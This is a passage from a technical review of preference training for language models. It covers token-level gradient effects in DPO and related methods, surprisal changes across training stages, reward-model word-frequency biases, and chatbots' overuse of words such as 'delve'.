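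No person judged the results at any point. GPT-4 had labelled the pairs for the two Base models, and the reward model PairRM those for the two Instruct models. Yoon and colleagues call a high win rate "human alignment", but a model decided which answers won. Wataoka and colleagues found that many model judges favour low-perplexity answers more strongly than people do, so a training method could raise or lower a model's win rate just by changing how predictable its text is.

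### Ignoring frequent tokens

Saini and colleagues used their deletion test to justify ignoring common tokens in training. They count a token type as common if it makes up more than 0.2% of the text in 4,000 training pairs. Roughly 50 types qualify, and they account for over a third of the tokens in the responses. The method leaves these tokens out of the DPO score but, like ConfPO, keeps the excluded tokens in the context. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised the length-controlled win rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 49.7% to 52.8%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 50.4% to 53.1%.

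Frequent tokens tend to be predictable, so the result seems to support ConfPO. But the gain depends heavily on how many token types are ignored. With Llama, ignoring about 25 types gave a win rate of 48.2%, and ignoring about 100 gave 42.7%, both worse than plain DPO. If the most common tokens only added noise, ignoring the top 25 should have given part of the gain. The erratic pattern suggests that the 50-type list suits this set-up, or that results vary a lot between training runs.

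Besides filler, the list for Llama 3 includes the marks for bold text and bullet points, line breaks, and the marker that ends a response. Ignoring these removes the most direct signal about formatting and length, both of which influence people's votes. The improvement might therefore come from learning less about layout rather than more about content.

Saini and colleagues also trained a model while ignoring 50 random token types, which made no difference (50.2%). This is a weak comparison, because most types in a model's vocabulary are rare and 50 random ones cover hardly any text. A random list would need about 21,000 types to cover as much text as the common types do. The researchers built such lists to compare word counts but did not train models with them. Here too, a reward model chose the preferred responses and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results.

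Other methods estimate each token's importance with an additional model. *TD-DPO* (2026) divides the field into methods that weight tokens differently, such as TIS-DPO and TGDPO, and methods that train only on selected tokens, such as ConfPO and SePO. SePO first trains a model with DPO, uses it to estimate how much each token contributes to the reward, and trains on the top 30%. In Saini and colleagues' comparison on Qwen, SePO reached 50.6% and TGDPO 51.4%. Methods based on quite different assumptions about which tokens matter all do a little better than plain DPO, so a small gain is poor evidence for any one of those assumptions.

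### Why improbable tokens get the largest updates

Before a language model outputs probabilities, it gives every token k in its vocabulary a score z, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

The log-probability of token k is therefore z(k) − log Σ exp(z(j)). Its derivative with respect to the token's own logit is

∂ log p(k) / ∂ z(k) = 1 − p(k)

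Raising the token's logit by a small amount raises its log-probability by 1 − p(k) times that amount. The derivatives of this log-probability with respect to the other logits are −p(j), and their absolute values also add up to 1 − p(k). *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the total size of the gradient as 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability.

| Probability of the token | Surprisal (bits) | Gradient on its own logit |
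|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.999 |

A token with a probability of 0.05 gets an update almost 50 times as large as one with 0.98. But the gradient of log p on the token's own logit is 1 − p, which can't exceed 1, so a 10-bit token gets hardly a larger update than a 4-bit one, and training barely distinguishes very surprising tokens from moderately surprising ones. Yoon and colleagues attribute the large gradients to division by p, because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. That is correct, but the gradient of p on the same logit is p(1 − p), so the division only cancels the factor of p.

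Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that, under mild assumptions, the size of the gradient at every layer of the network, not only at the logits, lies between two multiples of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. They also measured the gradient of all the parameters together and found that its size was roughly proportional to 1 − p.

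The preference label has no part in this derivation. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

−β × σ(−m) × [Σ gradients of log p over chosen tokens − Σ gradients of log p over rejected tokens]

where m is the current difference between the two responses' scores. The factor σ(−m) is the same for every token in the pair, and it is 0.5 at the start of training. Swapping the labels at that point reverses the direction of every update and leaves its size unchanged. If developers had assigned the labels by tossing a coin, the improbable tokens would still have received the largest updates.

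This also suggests why ConfPO closely resembles ordinary training. Suppose a response has 60 tokens with a probability of 0.98 and 40 with a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.79, so ConfPO keeps only the 40 less probable tokens. Their gradients add up to 20, while the gradients of the other 60 add up to 1.2, so the kept tokens already supply about 94% of the total in SimPO. Removing the rest changes little except the scale. ConfPO divides by 40 instead of 100, which makes each kept token count 2.5 times as much. A lower β can offset that, and ConfPO did generally work best with a lower β than SimPO.

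A gradient's effect depends on more than its size. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that when two responses begin with the same words, their gradients on those words cancel in DPO. In the pair about Australia's capital, "The capital of Australia is" has no effect, and nearly all of the update comes from "Sydney" and "Canberra". Here the largest updates fall on the words that decided the label. But a response with an unfamiliar surname and a false date would get large updates on both, even if the rater had noticed only the date.

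A better test would use new pairs labelled by people. Researchers could use a model trained with DPO on all tokens to predict each choice twice, once from the improbable tokens' share of the score and once from the predictable tokens' share. If the predictions from improbable tokens matched people's choices more often, even among words of similar frequency, those tokens would contain more information about human choices. That still would not show that raters relied on them.

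### A recurring habit against unique spans

A model can also fail to learn from the surprising spans even when raters relied on them. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 preference pairs. In 900 of them, the rater chose a response because of one surprising span, such as an apt example or a correct date, and no two pairs share a span. The other 100 choices had other causes. In all 1,000 pairs, the chosen response also has slightly more of some stylistic habit that the raters never noticed, such as opening with a compliment.

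Let the habit differ by 0.1 between the two responses in every pair, and let each decisive span count as a difference of 1. A simple reward model gives the habit a weight w and the span in pair i its own weight u(i). For the 900 pairs with such a span, it predicts

log-odds that the chosen response wins = 0.1 × w + 1 × u(i)

All weights start at zero, so the model gives each text in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, and each pair pushes a weight up by half the corresponding difference. The habit gets a push of 0.05 from each of 1,000 pairs, or 50 in total. Each span gets a single push of 0.5. The table shows the result of one training step with a learning rate of 0.01.

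| | Stylistic habit | One surprising span |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that affect its weight | 1,000 | 1 |
| Weight after one step | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Effect on the log-odds in a training pair | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Effect on the log-odds in a new pair | 0.05 | 0 |

The shared model learns the habit, which has ten times as much effect as the span that decided the choice, even in the pairs the model trained on. The old spans don't appear in a new pair, so only the habit has an effect there. Further training doesn't bring a span's effect up to the habit's, because every pair that raises the span's weight also raises the habit's.

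In this example, raters' choices depend heavily on surprising spans, but the reward model learns none of that dependence in training. Raters could reverse 900 choices if the spans were rewritten, but would reverse none if the habit were removed. The reward model would still predict new choices well as long as the better responses kept showing the habit, so measuring its accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

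The habit doesn't have to favour the chosen response every time. If it differed by 1 in every pair but favoured the chosen response in only 550 of the 1,000, the net push on its weight would again be 50. The habit can also outweigh each span even though improbable tokens have larger gradients. Suppose the habit is one extra token with a probability of 0.98 in each chosen response, and each span is one token with a probability of 0.05. The habit's gradients add up to 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, compared with 0.95 for each span. ConfPO would drop such a predictable token, but it would keep a habit whose words the policy assigns low probability.

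The result depends on the assumption that the spans have nothing in common. For instance, a large language model may represent 900 different spans as correct answers to the question. They would then share a single weight, which would get a push of 450 against the habit's 50, and the model would learn to prefer correct answers. The effect of training therefore depends on whether the policy or reward model already represents what the spans have in common. Accuracy may be easier to learn than wit, because jokes succeed for many different reasons.

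Dutulescu and colleagues make a related comparison in a real model. Their method, GAW-PO, addresses a problem with DPO, which penalises everything in a rejected response, including correct steps. For each rejected token, they check whether making it more probable would change the model in the same direction as learning the chosen response from that pair or the average chosen response in the dataset. If it matches either direction, they reduce the token's penalty. The average direction mostly reflects what many chosen responses share, like the habit in the toy example.

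Without a correction, a few surprising tokens would largely determine the direction for each chosen response. Dutulescu and colleagues therefore divide every chosen token's gradient by 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so that predictable tokens count about as much as surprising ones. This is nearly the opposite of ConfPO, but it also did better than DPO, averaging 42.0 on 11 benchmarks against 41.0 for DPO and 41.3 for TIS-DPO. The benchmarks test mathematics, reasoning, coding and factual questions, so they measure the models' abilities rather than people's preferences. The researchers didn't report how much of the gain came from the correction.

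### When improbable tokens do harm

The clearest evidence against favouring improbable tokens comes from tasks with checkable answers. Developers often train models on these tasks with a method called GRPO, which here involves no human preferences. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and every token in an answer that scores above the group's average receives the same reward.

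Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. In a single training step, they updated only the tokens with a probability below 0.25. This changed the probabilities of the predictable tokens more than updating those tokens directly did. In successful answers, slightly fewer than half of the tokens with a probability above 0.75 became more probable, although training was supposed to reinforce all of them. Excluding predictable tokens from the loss, as ConfPO does, therefore doesn't stop their probabilities from changing.

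Ignoring the predictable tokens throughout training made the model perform much worse, the opposite of ConfPO's result. Giving improbable tokens less weight improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance on the puzzles by about 36%. In mathematics the gain was only about one percentage point.

The Relative Surprisal Index, which Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Which Tokens Matter?*, is an attempt to reconcile such findings with the success of training on high-entropy tokens, as Wang and colleagues had done. It compares a token's surprisal with the entropy (expected surprisal) at its position:

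RSI = 1 − surprisal / entropy

The index is 0 for a token that is as surprising as expected, close to 1 for a very predictable token, and strongly negative for one that is far more surprising than expected. Lv and colleagues train only on tokens whose index is between −6 and an upper limit of 0.8 to 0.95, depending on the model. This excludes very predictable tokens and any token with more than seven times the expected surprisal. The table shows average accuracy on competition mathematics for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

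| Tokens used in training | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12.15% | 18.53% |
| All except the very predictable | 11.81% | 18.45% |
| All except the extremely surprising | 12.64% | 19.14% |
| All except both extremes | 14.25% | 21.83% |

Discarding only the predictable tokens, which is closest to what ConfPO does, brought no gain. There was a gain only when the researchers also discarded the extremely surprising tokens. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because they used one random seed and picked the upper limit on surprise that worked best for each model. The 3B model gained 3.3 points with its best limit but less than one point with either of the other two they tried.

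The same rule could discard the word that determines which text a person prefers. Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9, and "Sydney" and nine other cities 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.8 bits and "Sydney" has 6.6 bits of surprisal, about eight times as much, so its index is −7.3. The rule would exclude "Sydney" from training, even though that word makes the answer false.

Rewarding extremely improbable tokens can be harmful in mathematics, because a solution that contains a slip can still reach the correct final answer. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in answers that GRPO was rewarding. Claude found between 1,942 and 3,119 affected tokens at each stage they checked. Lou and colleagues then reduced the reward for tokens much more surprising than expected, which raised a 1.7B model's average accuracy on eight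 reasoning benchmarks from 28.6% to 31.8%. Some improbable tokens are useful, however. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) gives the example of "Wait", which can mark the point where a model reconsiders its approach.

Which tokens dominate the updates also depends on the training set-up. According to *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), improbable tokens dominate when the model trains on text it has just written. Probable tokens dominate as the model moves away from the version that wrote the text, because GRPO limits large changes in a token's probability, which mostly affects improbable tokens. DPO has no such limit. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) notes that a model rarely produces improbable tokens. A token with a probability of 0.001 gets a large update when it appears, but it appears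 on average only once in a thousand tries. In a fixed preference dataset, the token is already in the text, so the update always happens.

These findings don't carry over directly to human preference. When a program checks only the final answer, a bizarre remark halfway through doesn't affect the score, so rewarding the remark adds noise. But a human rater may have chosen or rejected the response because of the remark, in which case its improbable tokens are the main reason for the label.

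In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) found that DPO often makes both responses in a preference pair less probable, including the chosen one. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 nats in either direction. But the token that fell the most in each response typically fell by about 10 nats, making it about 22,000 times less probable, so a few outlying tokens accounted for much of the decline.

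To limit this, Im and colleagues penalize changes in the combined probability of the two responses, after adjusting for length. When they added this penalty to DPO, Llama's length-controlled win rate rose from 21.7% to 25.0%, and two other models also improved. With SimPO, the win rate fell slightly for two of the three models. Language models again provided the labels and verdicts. The result suggests large changes to a few tokens can make DPO less effective, but it doesn't show those tokens were irrelevant to the preference.

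In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) question whether tokens are the right unit. Because labels are noisy, dividing them among single tokens can amplify the noise. They argue that people judge claims, refusals and tone, which usually take at least a sentence to express. Their method first divides the reward among sentences, and then among the tokens in each sentence.

Chen and colleagues estimate a sentence's share of a reward model's score by replacing the sentence with several alternatives and recording how much the score changes. This is close to the experiment on dependence, but it uses a reward model instead of human raters. Researchers could add each sentence's surprisal to these records to test whether replacing a surprising sentence changes the score more than replacing a predictable one of the same length. The test would take little compute and could help them choose which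 edits to show to people.

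## What preference-trained models change in their text

Some developers publish the base model, the version after SFT and the version after DPO. Comparing these versions shows how each stage of training changes the text. If raters penalised unpredictable passages and DPO passed this on to the model, the text should become more predictable during DPO. In the best test so far, nearly all of the drop in surprisal came before DPO, during SFT, when the model was trained to imitate example answers.

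### Which tokens shift

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced a comparison that later studies have reused. They had an aligned model (one trained to act as an assistant) answer 1,000 prompts by always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's next token. On average, 77.7% of the aligned model's tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. They called the remaining 7.8% "shifted".

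Most shifted tokens were words like "Thank", "However", "Here" and "Remember", or parts of refusals and warnings. The facts in the answers came mostly from unshifted tokens. Shifts were more common near the beginning of an answer.

Every shifted token ranks fourth or lower under the base model, so its probability there is at most 0.25 and its surprisal is at least 2 bits. Training therefore adds some tokens to which the base model gives low probability, although people who use chatbots will expect an answer to open with "Thank you for asking!".

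The small share of shifted tokens understates how much the text changes, because the base model was always given the aligned model's preceding words. It could continue sensibly after "Thank you for asking! The", but might never have begun that way. Comparing ranks also misses changes in probability. A token with a probability of 0.3 under the base model and 0.95 under the aligned one may rank first in both, but the base model will write something else 70% of the time when its tokens are sampled.

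These shifts aren't specific to preference training. Lin and colleagues found that similar words shifted in all three aligned models they tested, although only Llama-2-Chat had been through RLHF and the other two had only SFT. Newer studies have made such comparisons for GRPO and similar methods that use checkable answers instead of human preferences. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found that SFT shifted a broader range of tokens than GRPO did, including many related to formatting and description. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), reinforcement learning changed far fewer positions than SFT and mostly reordered tokens that the base model already ranked highly.

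### Surprisal at each stage

Nik Khah and Bahreini measured the surprisal of stories from every stage of OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Each version wrote 20 stories of at most 220 tokens for each of ten prompts. To see whether the stories had become more predictable in general, the researchers scored each family's stories with the other family's base model, with the writing prompt in context. They also took each story's surprisal under its own family's final model and subtracted its surprisal under that family's base model. A negative difference means that training made the story more probable.

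| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2, surprisal under the outside model | Zephyr, surprisal under the outside model | OLMo-2, final minus base (nats per token) | Zephyr, final minus base (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.92 nats per token | 2.11 nats per token | +0.43 | +0.24 |
| SFT | −9.2% | −24.9% | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| DPO | −7.0% | −24.0% | −0.57 | −0.33 |
| Further reinforcement learning | −7.7% | – | −0.58 | – |

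Measured by the outside model, the whole drop in unpredictability came at SFT. DPO reversed a little of it, though for OLMo-2 the difference between the two stages is well within the margin of error. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that preference training mainly removes unpredictable wording. Zephyr's DPO stage used UltraFeedback, in which the preferred response was usually the more probable one, but Zephyr's stories became no more predictable to the outside model.

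DPO moved the stories closer to what the family's own final model would write. The measurement itself accounts for part of this shift, because a model gives its own text low surprisal. Nik Khah and Bahreini treat OLMo-2's DPO stories as cleaner evidence because neither scoring model wrote them. But the final model is the DPO model after one more stage of training, and the two models' stories scored nearly the same, so the DPO stories are almost the final model's own text.

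Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how predictable a model's text is to the model that writes it. Their measure, the branching factor, is the exponential of the average entropy per token, which can be read as the number of plausible next tokens. Alignment reduced it by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. In one set of models writing stories, it fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after SFT and to 2.17 after DPO. These values correspond to expected surprisals of 2.0, 1.2 and 1.1 bits per token.

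Whether SFT or DPO narrows a model's output more depends on the model. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion version, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. So DPO can narrow a model's output considerably, even if the text is no more predictable under an outside model. For example, a model might learn to call every heroine Elara. The name would then have almost no surprisal under that model but would still be unlikely under another.

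Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied two versions of OLMo 3 that went through the same training stages with different data. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT and 4% at DPO, while the Instruct version lost 38% and 23%. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct version started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint.

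Variety of wording held steady or rose as variety of meaning fell. On creative writing prompts, the Think version's wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A model can therefore tell much the same story each time and still use as wide a range of words as before.

Zephyr may also be an unusually strong case. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured how often a model's ten answers to a question were all nearly the same. This happened for 4.0% of questions with Zephyr and 0.5% with Tülu 3, which was trained on a different preference dataset and had an extra stage of reinforcement learning.

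### The same models as judges

If DPO teaches a model that predictable text is better, the model might also favour such text when it acts as a judge. The estimates described earlier showed almost no increase in this preference. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated that their data could have missed an increase of up to 2.7 percentage points in a judge's probability of picking the more predictable story on an average pair, or about 5 points on pairs with an unusually large difference in surprisal. OLMo-2's base model already favoured the more predictable story by about 2.6 points on an average pair, so the data can't rule out that this preference roughly doubled.

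Even these bounds may be too tight, because they rest on only ten prompts. Every pair also combined stories from different training stages, so a judge that preferred later stories for their coherence would appear to prefer predictable ones. Controlling for stage changed the sign of some of OLMo-2's estimates. Larger models might also behave differently.

DPO also doesn't directly train a model to judge which story is better, so a model could develop a bias in its writing without showing that bias when it compares stories.

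Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build fairer pairs from a single training stage. They sampled Zephyr's tokens more randomly, which raised surprisal by 0.77 nats per token but damaged some stories. In one, a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries". The two authors read eight pairs, four of them from ordinary sampling, without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. With so few pairs and no other raters, this is weak evidence about readers in general.

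They also checked three stories and found that only one of the seven sentences that broke a story's logic was among the most surprising quarter of sentences in its story. Chance would put about two there. The most surprising sentences included openings and odd premises, such as "a deep blue river with no name". Three stories are too few to prove anything, but they show how a penalty on surprisal could remove a story's best idea and leave its contradictions.

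### Frequent words in reward models

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for biases in the reward models themselves. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies (about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens each) as the answer. They repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest", then checked whether common English words received higher scores.

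| Question asks for | Models that scored frequent words higher | Same, after controlling for positive or negative meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The greatest thing | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| The best thing | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The worst thing | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The control matters because positive words tend to be more frequent, and a positive word is a better answer to two of the questions. With the control, the effect was significant in 15 of the 30 tests, compared with 25 without it. That is still far more than chance would produce, but the bias depends on the question. There are also exceptions, such as one model whose favourite answers included "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

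Christian and colleagues suggest that the bias towards frequent words may come from the base model, in which case raters need not have caused it. One-word answers are also very different from paragraphs, and a frequent word can be a surprising answer, as "the" would be to any of these questions. A simple extension would test whether a word's probability after the question, under a base model, predicts the scores better than its frequency does.

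### "Delve" and other favoured words

Chatbots became known for using "delve", which a bias towards frequent words doesn't explain. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overused in scientific abstracts and that scientists had begun using much more often without an obvious reason. In abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical research, "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. Based on its frequency alone, the word's surprisal fell from 22 bits to 16.

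The researchers then had 201 people in India compare abstracts with and without these words. In half of the 30 pairs, the version with the overused words had "delve" in its first sentence, and participants preferred the other version about 58% of the time. They had no clear preference in the remaining pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had learned to associate "delve" with AI. But ChatGPT had been told to work several of the words into each abstract, which may have made the writing worse.

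The follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem. The same researchers had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2-3B continue thousands of abstracts and compared their word counts. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 per million words, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. They then had the tuned model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts, and chose the 30 pairs of versions that were similar in length but differed most in how many favoured words they contained. They removed any version with "delve" or the other 20 words from the first study, so this study didn't test whether people like "delve".

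The researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there, and kept 213 after excluding careless participants. These participants chose the versions with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time, which would be statistically significant if every judgment were independent. But each person judged up to 20 pairs, and about 135 people judged each pair. The paper's model accounts for these repeated judgments and gives the same figure, but the reported test compares that figure with zero instead of 50%. Based on the reported numbers, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the preference is 1.5 standard errors from an even split (p ≈ 0.13). The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people like these words.

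When the wordier version in a pair contained "nuanced", it won 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The researchers noticed this difference only after seeing the data. If the difference is real, "nuanced" may have become another word that people recognise as typical of AI.

When developers trained the first chatbots, "delves" was rare in scientific abstracts and rarer still in everyday writing, so few readers would have expected it. Some commentators suggested that the word was more familiar to raters in countries such as Nigeria, but Juzek and Ward found no sign of this in samples of different varieties of English. Most of those samples had only about a million words, too few to show much about such a rare word.

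How surprising readers find "delve" now depends on what they read. The word is still uncommon in general, but someone who reads a lot of chatbot text may expect it after "This article". Models overuse other words too. *Antislop* (2025) compared 67 models with human writing and found that "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of them. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), "emphasize" appeared 5,180 times in the models' English text and 16 times in the human text. "Emphasize" was already familiar to readers, so overuse doesn't imply high surprisal.

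Variants of "voice barely a whisper" were among the most overused phrases of more than two thirds of the models in *Antislop*. "Barely" may be mildly unexpected, but "whisper" is easy to predict after it. Recent web pages contain many such phrases in AI-written text, so the phrases may be more predictable to a scoring model trained on those pages than they were to readers a few years ago. A study of old preference data should therefore use a scoring model from about the same time as the ratings.

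If people have come to dislike "delve", they did so as the word became more common, whereas a simple taste for familiar text would predict that they would like it more. Raters seem to respond to what a word suggests about the writer, which can change over time.

### Removal, addition or a change throughout

The changes in the text have at least three possible explanations, and more than one could be true. Training may remove surprising spans, add favoured words and phrases, or make the style more regular throughout.

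The table uses an invented 200-token story to show how each change would affect surprisal. In the first row, before any change, ten tokens have a surprisal of 12 nats each and the other 190 have 1.58 each, which gives about the same average as Zephyr's base stories. In the second row, ordinary tokens replace the ten surprising ones. In the third, four rare favoured words at 12 nats each replace ordinary tokens. In the last, every token's surprisal falls by a quarter.

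| | Average surprisal (nats) | Most surprising 5% of tokens | Other 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.10 | 12.0 | 1.58 |
| Surprising words removed | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Favoured words added | 2.31 | 12.0 | 1.80 |
| Style shifts throughout | 1.58 | 9.0 | 1.19 |

Removing the ten surprising words lowers the average by 25%, and so does shifting the whole style. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured the same drop after Zephyr's SFT, so their averages can't show whether SFT removed a few odd words or changed all the text slightly.

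*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) found that surprisal was both lower and less variable in GPT-4 Turbo's essays than in human ones. This could reflect the removal of the most unpredictable passages, but it could also reflect a uniform reduction, since lowering every token's surprisal by a quarter cuts the variance by 44%. The comparison with human writers also can't separate the effect of SFT or preference training from differences that the base model already had.

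*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a change throughout the text. In the study, base and aligned models continued the same human-written openings, in five genres, at about the same length. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged 98.5% of the aligned models' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models'. The aligned models had a different prompt format, but when three pairs of models received identical prompts, the gap was still 31 to 90 percentage points. However, a high detection rate doesn't prove that the whole style changed, because a detector could rely on a few words.

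Anand and colleagues also measured how long a run of words from each text appeared verbatim in a large collection written before 2023. The runs were shortest for the aligned models in all five genres. Aligned text can therefore be easy for a language model to predict even though its exact phrases are less common in human writing. Human readers may find it less predictable than one would expect from its surprisal.

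The clearest change at the preference stage is that models use favoured patterns more often. *Not X, but When* (2026) tracked an overused Mandarin construction similar to "not X but Y". In Tülu 3, its density rose by 0.019 at SFT and 0.154 at DPO, so DPO accounted for about 89% of the increase. In OLMo-2, it rose by 0.077 at SFT and 0.124 at DPO, though the SFT increase becomes a decrease if truncated answers are excluded. SFT alone can also produce such habits, as it raised the density by 0.131 in MiMo and 0.165 in InternLM2.

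The data better support the view that preference training adds habits to a model's text than the view that it removes surprises. Removing surprises should have lowered the text's surprisal under the outside model at the DPO stage, but surprisal didn't fall. The largest updates go to improbable tokens, but an update can raise a token's probability as well as lower it. For SFT, the data don't show whether training removed surprises or changed the text throughout.

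Researchers could use the stories that Nik Khah and Bahreini have released to separate these. They would compare the most surprising 5% of tokens and the remaining 95% at each stage, as in the invented example, controlling for position in the story. If the average stays the same at DPO but the most surprising tokens change from odd names and premises to favoured phrases, the removal of the odd ones and the addition of the phrases may be cancelling each other out.

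GPT-4, not people, labelled Zephyr's preference pairs, so connecting any such change to human raters would take another experiment. Researchers could train some copies of the same SFT model on pairs labelled by people and other copies on the same pairs with the labels shuffled. Changes that appear in both groups come from the training procedure or the responses themselves, and only the difference between the groups can come from the raters' choices.
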